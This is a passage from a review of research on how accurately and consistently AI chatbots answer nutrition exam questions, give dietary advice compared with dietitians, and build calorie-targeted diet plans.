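Here P is the share of pairs of runs that agree, averaged over the questions, and Pₑ is the share that would agree by chance, given how often the model uses each option. If a model uses four options equally often, Pₑ is 0.25. Kappa is 1 if the runs always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than by chance.

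| Technique | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.980 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Chain of thought | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.902 |
| Self-consistency | 0.977 | 0.982 | 0.938 |
| Retrieval | 0.985 | 0.977 | 0.991 |

Gemini with zero-shot prompting was the most consistent of the 12 combinations. Its kappa of 0.996 means that two of its runs differed on only about 3 of the 1,050 questions. It scored 90.8 percent, or about 97 errors a run, so it must have given nearly all of the same wrong answers every time. Kappa measures only how well a model's answers agree with each other, so repeating the same wrong answers doesn't lower it.

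Kappa also shows that the vote had few disagreements to settle. GPT-4o's kappa of 0.969 with chain of thought means that two runs differed on roughly 24 questions, while each run made about 60 errors. Even if every difference turned a right answer into a wrong one, the correlation between the errors of two runs would be about 0.78. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), on competition maths, gives a formula in which N votes with error correlation ρ count as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. Three votes at 0.78 count as about 1.2, so Azimi and colleagues' three runs were worth slightly more than one. Voting did make the answers steadier, particularly Gemini's, whose kappa rose from 0.902 to 0.938.

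Nagamori and colleagues found far less consistency in the chatbots that Japanese students could use. They asked four chatbots 30 questions, three from each field of the 2023 exam, and repeated every question ten times. Even Bing Precise, which scored highest overall, answered only about 10 percent of the questions correctly all ten times.

Their measure was Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of the ten replies that went to each of the five options. It is 0 if all ten replies are the same and 2.32 if they are spread evenly over the options. An eight-to-two split gives 0.72. Bing Creative averaged 0.67, ChatGPT 0.68, Bing Precise 0.84 and Bing Balanced 1.33. A chatbot would score about 1.33 if it gave one answer six times and two others twice each. ChatGPT was more consistent than Bing Precise, although it got far fewer questions right.

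Nagamori and colleagues also combined accuracy and stability in a Precision Focus Index, which multiplies the share of correct answers by a term that grows as the wrong answers become more alike. ChatGPT scored 0.48 and Bing Precise 0.50, a much smaller gap than between their exam scores. The index seems a poor way to rate a study aid, because a chatbot scores higher if it gives the same wrong answer each time, and students are more likely to believe consistent mistakes than varying ones.

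Temperature probably explains much of the difference between the American and Japanese results. Azimi and colleagues used the models' programming interfaces, which let them set it to 0. People using a chatbot's website generally can't do this, and Nagamori and colleagues cite reports that the usual default is 0.7 to 0.8. The studies also differed in models, language and number of repeats, and Bing could search the web. Still, the Japanese figures are the better guide to what the public would have seen at the time.

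People often check a chatbot by asking it the same question twice. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but these results show that matching answers are only weak reassurance. *Performance of DeepSeek and ChatGPT* describes the same pattern on a Chinese nursing exam, where GPT-4o's answers were highly consistent but consistently right much less often. Its errors were mostly systematic, so repeating a question would rarely have exposed them.

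### Giving the model a library

Asking again won't fix errors that come from wrong facts in a model's memory, but supplying the right facts might. Retrieval cut GPT-4o's errors from 84.8 to 75.8. The improvement came on difficult and expert questions and in the foodservice and management domains, while GPT-4o's answers on nutrition care got slightly worse. Retrieval made Claude and Gemini less accurate.

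Gemini's errors on nutrition care rose from 26.2 to 35.6, which accounts for most of its overall loss. Azimi and colleagues noticed that it sometimes relied on the retrieved passages over its training, even when the passages were irrelevant. One question was about diet for patients on linezolid, an antibiotic that can interact with foods such as aged cheese. The search retrieved the wrong passages, and Gemini replied that "The provided text does not contain the answer to the question". Another was about when weight and body mass index (BMI) peak. The passages were about BMI, but Gemini replied that the text "does not contain information about when weight and BMI peak".

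In both cases the search found text on the right topic that lacked the information needed. Cosine similarity measures whether two texts are about similar things, so a general page on BMI can easily rank above the one sentence that gives an age. Azimi and colleagues also suspect that long or ambiguous questions made the right chunk harder to find. The problem is common in medicine. *Ruling Out to Rule In* (2026) cites work by Xiong and colleagues in which as few as 22 percent of the passages retrieved for medical question sets were relevant.

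Giving a model the right information doesn't guarantee correct answers. Nagamori and colleagues gave ChatGPT the exam questions with the correct answers and short explanations, then asked it the same questions. Its score rose only from 42.8 to 53.5 percent. It improved in five fields, including clinical nutrition and food service management, but not in the others. GPT-3.5 seems likely to have failed to use the text it was given, perhaps because the text was too long for it to handle. Nagamori and colleagues instead see the result as a sign that prompting can't make up for gaps in a model's knowledge or reasoning, but answering questions takes little of either when the answers are supplied. Newer models are much better at using long prompts, so we can probably infer little about them from this result.

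### A test on heart-health questions

Retrieval did much better in a study of open questions about diet and heart disease. *Evaluating Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhancement* (Parameswaran, Bernard and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, the search-based chatbot Perplexity and Meta's openly available Llama 3 with a version of Llama 3 that could draw on about 15,000 words from the American Heart Association (AHA), mainly its 2021 dietary guidance and its web pages on healthy eating. For each question, the system retrieved the five passages closest to the question.

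Parameswaran and colleagues asked every system the same 30 questions three times each. A preventive cardiology dietitian helped develop the questions, which covered subjects such as cooking oils, sodium, eggs, alcohol and the ketogenic diet. Three of the researchers graded the answers against the AHA guidance.

| Measure (average) | Llama 3 with retrieval | Llama 3 | Perplexity | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
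| Appropriateness (0 to 1) | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Reliability across repeats (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Guideline citation (0 to 2) | 2.00 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Potential harm (0 to 1) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 11.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |

The graders marked plain Llama 3's answers to about 16 of 30 question sets as potentially harmful, and none once it had access to the library. The harmful answers mostly gave firm advice without knowing the person's circumstances. One recommended an egg a day without allowing for people with high cholesterol, and another set 1,600 to 1,700 calories for a person whose size it didn't know. Zero in 30 is encouraging but compatible with a true rate of up to about one in ten. The differences in harm between the retrieval system and GPT-4o or Perplexity were not statistically significant.

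Every system's answers varied when questions were repeated. When asked how to reduce sodium, Perplexity gave a limit of 1,500 milligrams a day for people with heart failure or high blood pressure in one reply, a general limit of under 2,000 in another, and under 2,300 in a third. The retrieval system answered appropriately all three times on 19 of the 30 questions, compared with 12 for plain Llama 3, 9 for Perplexity and 8 for GPT-4o.

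The comparison favoured the retrieval system in several ways, though. The AHA guidance was both the system's library and the marking scheme, and it gave explicit advice on 28 of the 30 questions, a far better match than most searches achieve. The guideline score measured whether a reply cited a genuine guideline with a working link, and the system's prompt included a sample answer showing how to cite. The results show that a model can stick closely to a short, well-chosen document, but not how much of the gain came from retrieval rather than the sample answer, or what would happen with a question outside the library.

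Parameswaran and colleagues had told the retrieval system to refer people to a dietitian or doctor for such questions. A referral would lower the score on a multiple-choice exam, as Gemini's non-answers did, but it is a reasonable reply to a patient on linezolid.

The systems still invented things when they gave citations or had a library to draw on. The retrieval system cited pages outside its library, and some of those links did not work, including one to a protein recommendation from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Asked for high-protein snacks, Perplexity cited eight Yelp listings, a runner's blog and three commercial sites. Answers based on the open web depend on the quality of the pages retrieved, and even a curated source can mislead. In tests of the food-logging app *SnappyMeal* (2025), retrieval gave the best estimates of protein, carbohydrate and fat, but a single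 bad entry for bacon could distort the total for a whole meal.

### Now that models reason by default

The gap between zero-shot and chain-of-thought prompting has mostly closed, because models now reason without being told to. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Someone who types a plain question into one of them gets most of the benefit that Azimi and colleagues got from GPT-4o by adding an instruction to reason.

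Models that aren't set to reason often do so anyway. Ariel and colleagues asked 29 open-weight models (models anyone can download) for only the final answer to problems from two maths sets. The models wrote more than a few words 43 percent of the time, and about two-thirds of those longer replies contained real reasoning steps. This can greatly reduce the measured gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. Chain of thought improved the commercial model Qwen4-Max by only 2.7 points over answers it gave when asked for the result alone, but by 16.0 points over answers that the researchers began for it and cut off after a few words, which left no room to reason.

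GPT-4o may also have worked through some calculations in its zero-shot runs. If so, its 2.4-point gain from chain of thought understates what reasoning contributed. A dietitian exam study comparing the two prompts on a 2026 flagship model would capture little of reasoning's effect, because the model would usually reason under both.

Whether an explicit instruction to reason step by step still helps depends on the task. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) argues that it may even conflict with how a reasoning model would approach a problem on its own. But Ophthalmology Times' *Reasoning prompts sharpen multimodal AI on bilingual ophthalmology exam questions* (2026) reports that prompting ChatGPT-5 this way raised its score by about 15 percent on English questions and 10 percent on Chinese ones. Those questions involved images, so they are a poor match for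 the dietitian exam.

Reasoning improves scores less on exams that mostly test knowledge. In *Evaluating the Performance of DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 Versus OpenAI Models*, OpenAI's reasoning models o1 pro and o3-mini scored 75.0 and 75.8 percent on China's medical licensing exam, and GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 75.3. GPT-4o's results on nutrition care fit this pattern. Better reasoning probably helps a 2026 chatbot more with adding up a day's calories than with knowing which foods a kidney patient should avoid, although newer models also know more.

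Reasoning has not made voting over repeated answers more useful. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model with reasoning on and off, keeping everything else about each model the same. Each version answered every question eight times, at a temperature of 0.6. For the smaller model, on a set of hard four-option science questions, two wrong answers to the same question matched 77 percent of the time with reasoning on and 65 percent with it off. Wrong answers spread at random over the three wrong options would match a third of the time. Reasoning raised the match rate in all ten comparisons. It also made the models wrong less often, which left fewer questions for a vote to correct, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Althoubi tried seven methods that give more weight to answers that seem more confident,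 across eight models and five question sets, and none reliably beat a simple majority.

Polling several different chatbots has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions. Models that learned nutrition from much the same web pages may well share mistakes about food too, so agreement among three chatbots about a supplement does not amount to three independent opinions.

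Older and newer studies give little support for telling a chatbot that it is an expert. Nagamori and colleagues began their questions to ChatGPT with "You are a highly experienced registered dietitian", and in another test named a field for it to specialise in. Neither prompt raised its score, overall or in any field. Ariel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which such personas made no significant difference in most cases across six models. A role may still change the tone or length of a reply, which an exam score wouldn't measure.

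Consistency remains a problem when the task is open-ended. *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility* tested several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on writing diet plans for people with a hormonal disorder that affects the ovaries and metabolism. ChatGPT-4 reproduced the nutrient content of its own plans fairly well, but the other models generally did so poorly. Some variety in meals is welcome, but if the protein or calories change a good deal each time someone asks, the diet they follow depends partly on when they asked.

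## Expert and patient ratings of written answers

Kirk, van Eijnatten and Camps (2023), in *Comparison of Answers between ChatGPT and Human Dieticians to Common Nutrition Questions*, collected the questions dietitians hear most often, along with the dietitians' answers, and put the same questions to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Then 27 other dietitians and nutrition experts graded both sets of answers. ChatGPT got better grades on five of the eight questions and similar grades on the other three.

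In most later studies, researchers take real questions or write their own, get one answer from a model and one from a dietitian, and ask raters to score both for things like accuracy, clarity and empathy. The raters usually don't know who wrote which answer, which is called blinding. Some researchers have experts grade only the model's answers. Unlike a multiple-choice exam, both designs test the kind of text that a person asking for advice would read.

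Ratings are still intrinsic evaluation, because they measure the quality of one reply and the person who asked takes no part in the study. In *Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice* (2026), experts graded four chatbots' advice for people with cirrhosis, which is severe scarring of the liver. The researchers note that they evaluated written recommendations, not patients' understanding, behaviour or health.

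Dietitians also get no credit in this format for replying with a question. Asking "What do you usually eat on a workday?" is often the right way to start a consultation, but a rater scoring completeness would probably mark it down.

### ChatGPT against dietitians' answers on the web

Ayres, Nadery and Henfridsson report the widest gap between a model and dietitians in *Evaluation of AI-generated versus registered dietitian-authored nutrition responses* (2026). They collected 247 questions from eight websites where verified dietitians answer the public, and picked 100 at random. In September 2024 they pasted each one into a fresh ChatGPT-4o session with no further instructions. Eight licensed US dietitians scored the answers for quality and empathy on 5-point scales and gave each an overall mark out of 100. The raters did not know the source of the answers or the purpose of the study.

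| Measure | ChatGPT-4o | Dietitians |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 2.56 |
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 4.62 | 3.21 |
| Overall mark (out of 100) | 91.1 | 66.8 |
| Answers scoring 4 or more for quality | 96% | 3% |
| Answers scoring 4 or more for empathy | 97% | 14% |
| Reading ease (0 to 100, higher is easier) | 46.2 | 53.5 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Length in words | 265 | 241 |

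The dietitians did better only on readability. Their shorter words gave them a higher reading-ease score, but ChatGPT used shorter sentences, and the two scored equally on the school-grade formula. Both wrote well above the sixth-to-eighth-grade level that US health agencies recommend for the public.

The gap in quality and empathy is hard to interpret, mainly because no rater scored both kinds of answer. To avoid tiring the volunteers, Ayres and colleagues gave ChatGPT's answers to four raters and the dietitians' answers to the other four. If the second group were stricter, the dietitians' answers would score lower even if they were just as good. The significance tests compare 100 answers with 100 answers and don't account for there being only four raters on each side.

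The size of ChatGPT's lead also depends on the scale. When the 5-point scales are converted to 0–100, ChatGPT led by 48 points on quality and 35 on empathy, but by only 24 on the overall mark, which was supposed to combine the two. The raters put the average dietitian's answer between "poor" and "moderate" for quality but still gave it two-thirds of the marks overall. Ayres and colleagues call a score of 4 or more "acceptable", although 4 meant "good" on their scale, so the 3 percent figure doesn't mean the other 97 percent of the dietitians' answers were unacceptable.

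The dietitians had also written their answers for public web pages, often briefly, without knowing that anyone would grade them. The definition of quality covered clarity and ease of reading as well as clinical accuracy, so a polished answer could score higher without being more correct. The raters left no written comments, so the factual errors in each set of answers can't be counted.

### When dietitians get the same instructions

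Most of the gap disappeared when dietitians and models worked under similar conditions and the same people graded all the answers. *ChatGPT-4o and 4o1 Preview as Dietary Support Tools* (Talay, Lagesen and colleagues, 2025) drew its questions from Eucalyptus, a company that runs online weight-loss programmes with medication. The paper lists Eucalyptus as an author affiliation, and the company could save money if a model did some of its coaching.

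Three Eucalyptus dietitians wrote ten questions based on what their patients ask, including some about the drugs. Each question was 40 to 92 words long, whereas seven of the eight questions that Kirk and colleagues used were single sentences of ten words or fewer. Two other Eucalyptus dietitians answered all ten, as did ChatGPT-4o and o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. All four had the same patient profile and a 200-word limit, and the models also got a description of a dietitian's role. Four outside dietitians, who did not know who had written each answer, scored the answers from 0 to 10 for scientific correctness, comprehensibility, empathy and actionability (how easily the patient could act on the advice).

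Neither dietitian scored significantly higher than either model on any question. GPT-4o beat both dietitians on one question and one of them on another, and o1-preview beat one dietitian on a third. Across all ten questions, the two models and the two dietitians scored about the same on correctness, comprehensibility and empathy. GPT-4o scored higher than both dietitians on actionability. Talay and colleagues suggest this may be because models follow a list of instructions exactly, while people leave out what seems secondary.

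With ten questions, only a large difference would have been statistically significant, so the result doesn't show that the models were as good as the dietitians. Two dietitians are also a small sample of the profession. On one question, the graders gave one dietitian a median score of 7 and the other a 5. On another, the only significant difference was between the two dietitians.

Dai, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Using Large Language Models to Generate Dietary Feedback Similar to Human Experts*. They used 20 real cases from a Chinese weight-management app, where users log their meals and dietitians comment on them. Two nutrition experts wrote a comment for each case and a third checked it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, commented on the same cases. Four clinical dietitians, with nearly ten years of practice on average, scored every comment in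 random order without knowing who or what had written it.

All three models scored significantly higher than the experts on empathy, and GPT-4 scored highest. The models also scored higher on completeness, but their comments were longer. Raters often called the models' comments wordy and too formal, and they noted that GPT-4 had wrongly treated corn as a refined grain. In another comment, GPT-4 advised eating more calories in one bullet point and fewer in another.

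Dai and colleagues trained a version of ChatGLM3-6B on 7,305 comments that GPT-3.5 had rewritten from real dietitians' messages. This version did as well as the human experts on usefulness and professionalism, and the dietitians rated it significantly above GPT-4 as a source of templates for their own replies. Dai and colleagues warn that the raters may have been rewarding a familiar local style rather than better advice.

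Experts who write 20 careful comments for a study also set a higher standard than everyday service does. The app's dietitians had commented on only about 30 percent of the meals users logged, in messages averaging 40 Chinese characters. The web answers that Ayres and colleagues used are probably closer to the free advice people can get. The comparisons by Talay and Dai are a better guide to how models perform against dietitians who have time and clear instructions.

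### What people with diabetes thought

Dietitians and patients may notice different things in the same answer. For *DiaGuide-LLM*, Skjervold, Sævig and colleagues (2025) recruited 273 people in Norway. Of these, 175 had diabetes and didn't work in health care, and another 81 were health workers, 48 of whom also had diabetes. The 113 questions came from diabetes associations' websites and similar sources, and many were not about food. Doctors, nurses and diabetes educators wrote the human answers. GPT-4o was instructed to give short replies in compassionate language.

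Each participant saw up to ten questions, each with one answer from either GPT-4o or a professional, and scored the answer from 1 to 5 for knowledge, helpfulness and empathy. This produced 1,810 ratings. GPT-4o scored higher in 46.7 percent of comparisons, the professionals scored higher in 23.3 percent, and 30 percent were ties.

These percentages can't be shares of the 1,810 ratings, because no participant saw two answers to the same question. They match 14, 7 and 9 out of 30, and 14 out of 30 would also give the published confidence interval for GPT-4o's share, 28.8 to 64.5 percent. The main result therefore seems to be based on about 30 comparisons of grouped scores.

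The individual ratings differed only slightly between GPT-4o and the professionals. The typical score was 4 for both on all three measures. Participants with diabetes gave top marks for empathy in 24 percent of their ratings of GPT-4o's answers and 17 percent of their ratings of the professionals' answers. The gap was widest among people with the least schooling, who rated GPT-4o's empathy 3.91 on average and the professionals' 3.55. This difference of 0.36 points is about a quarter of the gap that Ayres and colleagues reported.

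Skjervold and colleagues didn't check any answers for accuracy, so the participants' "knowledge" scores show only how well informed an answer seemed to them. Some participants had trouble judging questions about a type of diabetes they didn't have. Others commented that they had learned a lot, and someone who is learning from an answer would have trouble spotting its mistakes.

Human answers did not score higher on empathy in any of these four comparisons. This is fairly good evidence that a model can write in a caring tone at least as well as a busy professional does, but much weaker evidence about empathy in counselling, because the raters scored single replies to somebody else's question. Tone may also matter little once it is good enough. In the study by Ayres and colleagues, ChatGPT's overall marks correlated with its quality scores (0.80) but not significantly with its empathy scores,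 perhaps because nearly all of the empathy scores were already close to the maximum.

### Answers marked against a standard

Being better than a hurried reply on a website does not make an answer good enough. In *Assessing the Quality of ChatGPT's Dietary Advice for College Students*, Liao, Chang and Lai (2024) had 30 Taiwanese dietitians grade GPT-3.5's answers on their own. The five questions covered everyday student problems such as cutting down on processed food. Their wording was realistic because 20 students from non-medical departments had shown the researchers what they would type.

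The dietitians gave the answers average scores of about 8 out of 10 for readability. Average scores for completeness, practicality and understandability were lower and more mixed, ranging from 6.2 to 7.9. The dietitians judged that the answers fully taught what a student would need to know in each situation less than 40 percent of the time, and only 7.5 percent of the time for the lowest-rated question.

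The dietitians wrote 242 comments, 155 of which raised concerns. The most common concern, raised 52 times, was that the advice was not thorough or rigorous enough and could mislead. Another 23 comments pointed out errors, such as ChatGPT recommending ham as a good source of protein in an answer about eating less processed food. Although the dietitians found its advice to students incomplete, ChatGPT got 84 percent right on a 32-question nutrition test, compared with an average of 77 percent for Taiwanese students.

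Solomon and Laye (2025), in *The sports nutrition knowledge of large language model (LLM) artificial intelligence (AI)*, tested six chatbots on both written advice and exam questions. In the first experiment, they asked the chatbots how to eat for marathon training and on race day. They put each question in a one-sentence version and a long version that gave the chatbot a role and a list of requirements. The two researchers then marked each answer, without knowing which chatbot wrote it, against a checklist taken from the position statements of sports and nutrition bodies. In the second experiment, the same chatbots answered 111 multiple-choice questions like those on the US certification exam for sports dietitians.

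These are the scores from the first of two test days:

| Chatbot | Written answer, short prompt | Written answer, detailed prompt | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 71% | 64% | 77% |
| ChatGPT-4o mini | 66% | 58% | 73% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66% | 58% | 85% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 58% | 56% | 69% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39% | 61% | 89% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | 48% | 74% |

Over both days, multiple-choice scores ranged from 61 to 89 percent and written scores from 31 to 74 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of six chatbots on the exam but fifth on written answers to short prompts, so the top exam score did not indicate the best answers to a runner's plain question.

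Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably didn't lack the knowledge, since its written score rose by 22 points when the prompt spelled out what to cover. Solomon and Laye use "accuracy" to mean the share of the expected points that an answer included, so a correct but brief reply scores badly. The checklist for race day has 11 points, including examples of foods and a recommendation to see a dietitian, and the two Claude models did poorly on those two points. The percentages also appear to be scores from 1 to 5 divided by five, in which case an answer with none of the expected points would still get 20 percent.

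In *Is ChatGPT an Effective Tool for Providing Dietary Advice?* (2024), two dietitians independently compared each piece of ChatGPT's advice with clinical guidelines. They recorded whether the guidelines supported it, contradicted it or didn't mention it, and separately listed any guideline recommendations that ChatGPT had left out. Recording omissions separately from mistakes is more informative because they are different problems for the person reading the answer.

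*Large Language Models for Nutritional Counseling* (Hruška, Jílková and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent models. The researchers invented four patients, with obesity, osteoporosis, inflammatory bowel disease and endometriosis, and had the 2025 and 2026 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, LeChat and Llama advise each one. Ten experts each scored all 40 consultations from 1 to 5 on accuracy, personalisation, comprehensiveness, user-friendliness, safety and overall quality.

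ChatGPT and Gemini did best, followed by DeepSeek, LeChat and Llama. Most models improved between 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT and DeepSeek the most. Personalisation was still the weakest area. All the models tended to assume a Western diet, so a person who eats rice and lentils could get a plan built around oats and yoghurt.

Liao and colleagues attributed the impersonal advice partly to students not mentioning their health when they asked. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models also adapted their advice poorly for the invented patients, whose diagnoses were provided. No dietitian answered the same four cases, so the scores don't show whether one would have done better.

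### How much the raters agree

Two experts often give the same answer different scores. Hruška and colleagues report that agreement between individual raters was only fair to moderate, but that the reliability of the ten raters' combined scores was excellent. Both can be true, because averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each rater. If *r* is the reliability of one rater's scores, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect agreement, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is:

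*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.5, the average score from ten raters has a reliability of 5 / 5.5, or 0.91, compared with 0.80 for four raters and 0.67 for two. Many studies of diet advice use four raters or fewer, so their scores are noisier than those of Hruška's panel.

A clear marking scheme improves reliability more than extra raters do. Solomon and Laye had only two raters, but the reliability of their average was 0.893, which implies about 0.81 for a single rater. The raters checked answers against a list of expected points, such as 30 to 90 grams of carbohydrate an hour during a race, which leaves less room for personal judgement than asking whether a reply is "good".

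Averaging doesn't remove a bias that a whole group shares. In *Efficacy of Large Language Models in Providing Evidence-Based Patient Education* (2025), gastroenterologists and dietitians scored the same chatbot answers about diet and coeliac disease. The gastroenterologists' average accuracy scores out of 5 were 4.2 for ChatGPT, 4.4 for Claude and 4.6 for Gemini, while the dietitians' were 3.1, 3.5 and 3.4. Judging from the figures, there were only two dietitians, who may have been strict. But dietitians know the subject in more detail and may have seen errors that the doctors missed. The difference of about one point between the groups is also more than half the quality gap between ChatGPT and dietitians in the study by Ayres and colleagues, which used separate groups of raters.

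Similar totals can also hide disagreement about individual answers. In *Digital twin–supported behavioral intention in mothers of young children* (2026), three dietitians each judged 30 answers from a version of Llama 3 and found 19, 17 and 19 of them appropriate. The 11 answers the first dietitian rejected and the 13 the second rejected could in principle have been entirely different. The ratings could still detect a large improvement, since the dietitians approved 27, 26 and 28 answers after the researchers trained the model on a food composition database.

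Extra raters also can't make up for having too few questions. In the Taiwanese study, thirty dietitians graded five answers, which gives a precise rating of those answers but only a rough idea of how well the chatbot would answer other questions students might ask. Hruška and colleagues used four patients, and Talay and colleagues used ten questions. Researchers also tend to grade one reply to each question, although a chatbot's advice can change when the same question is repeated, as the heart-health study showed.

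### One dangerous line in a good answer

*Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines* (2026) includes an invented 46-year-old patient with obesity and chronic kidney disease who takes losartan, a blood pressure drug. The answer key includes limits for her calories, protein and sodium, and advice to eat high-potassium foods in moderation.

A chatbot might give her kind, clear and thorough advice on losing weight and cutting salt, but also suggest a potassium-based salt substitute. Kidney disease and losartan can both raise potassium in the blood, and too much potassium can stop the heart. If raters gave this reply 5 each for empathy, clarity, completeness and usefulness and 1 for safety, it would average 4.2, above the threshold of 4 that Ayres and colleagues used. Averaging over raters can also hide the danger. If nine out of ten raters overlooked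 the suggestion and gave 5 for safety, and the tenth noticed it and gave 1, the safety score would be 4.6.

In *Evaluating large language model-generated oncology nutrition responses*, Ruíz Núñez (2026) proposes a way to rate nutrition advice for people with cancer, whom fasting, a restrictive diet or the wrong supplement can seriously harm. Raters would score each answer separately on five criteria: clinical and nutritional appropriateness, safety, communication, transparency and the robustness of the system. A high score on one criterion couldn't make up for a low score on another, and a critical safety flag would veto the answer regardless of its other scores.

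This is surely right for the kidney patient, since a warm tone doesn't make up for the mistake about the salt substitute. Diet plans show the same need. In *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility*, plans from models with higher expert scores still raised safety red flags. But the framework is only a proposal. Ruíz Núñez intends it as the basis for a rating form, which researchers would then have to test.

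The main difficulty is deciding who can veto an answer. If each rater wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless answers and any one of ten raters could veto, about 40 percent of harmless answers would fail (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Requiring a majority solves that problem but would let the salt substitute through if only one rater noticed it. The multimorbidity study flagged answers by strict majority of a panel of LLM judges and reported the flags separately from the coverage score. A better rule might be to let any rater flag an answer and have a specialist in that disease decide whether the flag stands.

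Flags for dangerous advice would also be rare, so studies would need many more answers to find them. If a chatbot gave dangerous advice once in every 50 answers, a ten-question study would miss it about 82 percent of the time. With 100 questions, the chance of missing it would fall to about 13 percent, if the raters recorded what was wrong. Dietitians' answers would need the same check, because people also make dangerous mistakes and a chatbot's error rate is hard to interpret without theirs for comparison.

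## Diet plans and calorie estimates checked against reference values

Researchers can check a menu more objectively than a written answer, because food tables list the energy and nutrients in each food. They ask a chatbot for a day's meals with amounts in grams, enter every item into dietary software, and compare the totals with a target. The target may be a calorie count, a national guideline, or a dietitian's menu for the same person. Other researchers weigh a meal, give the chatbot a photo or description of it, and compare its estimate with their own figure.

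Both designs still involve some judgement. Food tables list averages, and someone has to decide how much oil goes on a salad if the menu doesn't give an amount.

### Hitting a calorie target

*Diet Quality and Caloric Accuracy in AI-Generated Diet Plans* (Kaya Kaçar, Kaçar and Avery, 2025) compared one-day weight-loss menus from Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT 4.0. Each chatbot wrote ten menus for a man and a woman aged 35, at five levels from 1,400 to 1,800 calories. Seven of ChatGPT's menus, five of Copilot's and two of Gemini's came within 10 percent of the target. Half of Gemini's menus missed the target by 20 percent or more, and none of ChatGPT's did. A 20 percent error on an 1,800-calorie menu is 360 calories, most of the 500-calorie daily cut that dietitians often plan for weight loss.

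The prompts in that test stated the calorie target, which most people don't know. *Is ChatGPT an Effective Tool for Providing Dietary Advice?* cites an experiment by Papastratis and colleagues in which GPT-4's plans missed the person's energy needs by 27.7 percent. When the prompt included the target, the error fell to 3.4 percent. GPT-3.5's error fell only from 19.6 to 17.3 percent. GPT-4 was evidently much better at building a menu to meet a given target than at working out the target itself.

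Longer plans are harder for chatbots to get right. In *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, Dobrowolski (2026) used free accounts in May 2026 to ask ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5), Gemini 2.5 Flash and Copilot for 35-day plans in Polish, with targets of 2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 calories a day. Every model's plans fell short of every target, by 284 to 546 calories on a typical day. In the best case, 37 percent of a model's days came within 10 percent of the target, and none of Gemini's 2,000-calorie days did.

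ChatGPT's plans for 2,000 calories a day averaged 1,711. Someone of normal weight who needed 2,000 calories and followed the plan for all 35 days would fall about 10,000 calories short, enough to lose roughly a kilogram unintentionally. Dobrowolski suspects that the models often left out cooking fat. A tablespoon of oil has about 120 calories, so two or three tablespoons a day would make up the smaller shortfalls.

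Dobrowolski asked for five weeks of menus at once, and the prompt also required them to follow Polish dietary guidelines, have a low environmental impact and stay within a budget of 110 zloty a week, so these results don't show that GPT-5.5 is worse at menus than GPT-4 was. But a person planning real meals may well want all of that.

### What the menus contained

Kaya Kaçar and colleagues also scored their 30 menus on the Diet Quality Index-International, which gives up to 100 points in four categories:

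| Category | What it measures | Maximum | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | Food groups and sources of protein | 20 | 19.8 |
| Adequacy | Enough vegetables, fruit, grains, fibre, protein, iron, calcium and vitamin C | 40 | 34.1 |
| Moderation | Limits on fat, saturated fat, cholesterol, sodium and empty calories | 30 | 17.7 |
| Balance | Proportions of carbohydrate, protein and fat, and of different fats | 10 | 0.3 |
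| Total | | 100 | 71.8 |

The three chatbots' total scores were within about a point of each other. Kaya Kaçar and colleagues count any total above 70 as satisfactory, but a menu can pass 70 with almost no points for balance, and all ten of ChatGPT's menus scored zero for balance. The researchers suggest that low-calorie menus leave little room to get the proportions right. They didn't score any menus by dietitians, so it isn't clear how much better a dietitian would have done at 1,400 calories.

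Ozlu Karahan and Kenger (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o for Weight Management*, compared ChatGPT-4o with dietitians. They invented 18 people aged 20 who were overweight or obese, and asked the chatbot for an ordinary weight-loss menu, a ketogenic menu (very low in carbohydrate) and an intermittent-fasting menu for each. The two researchers, both dietitians, then wrote their own menus for the same 54 requests.

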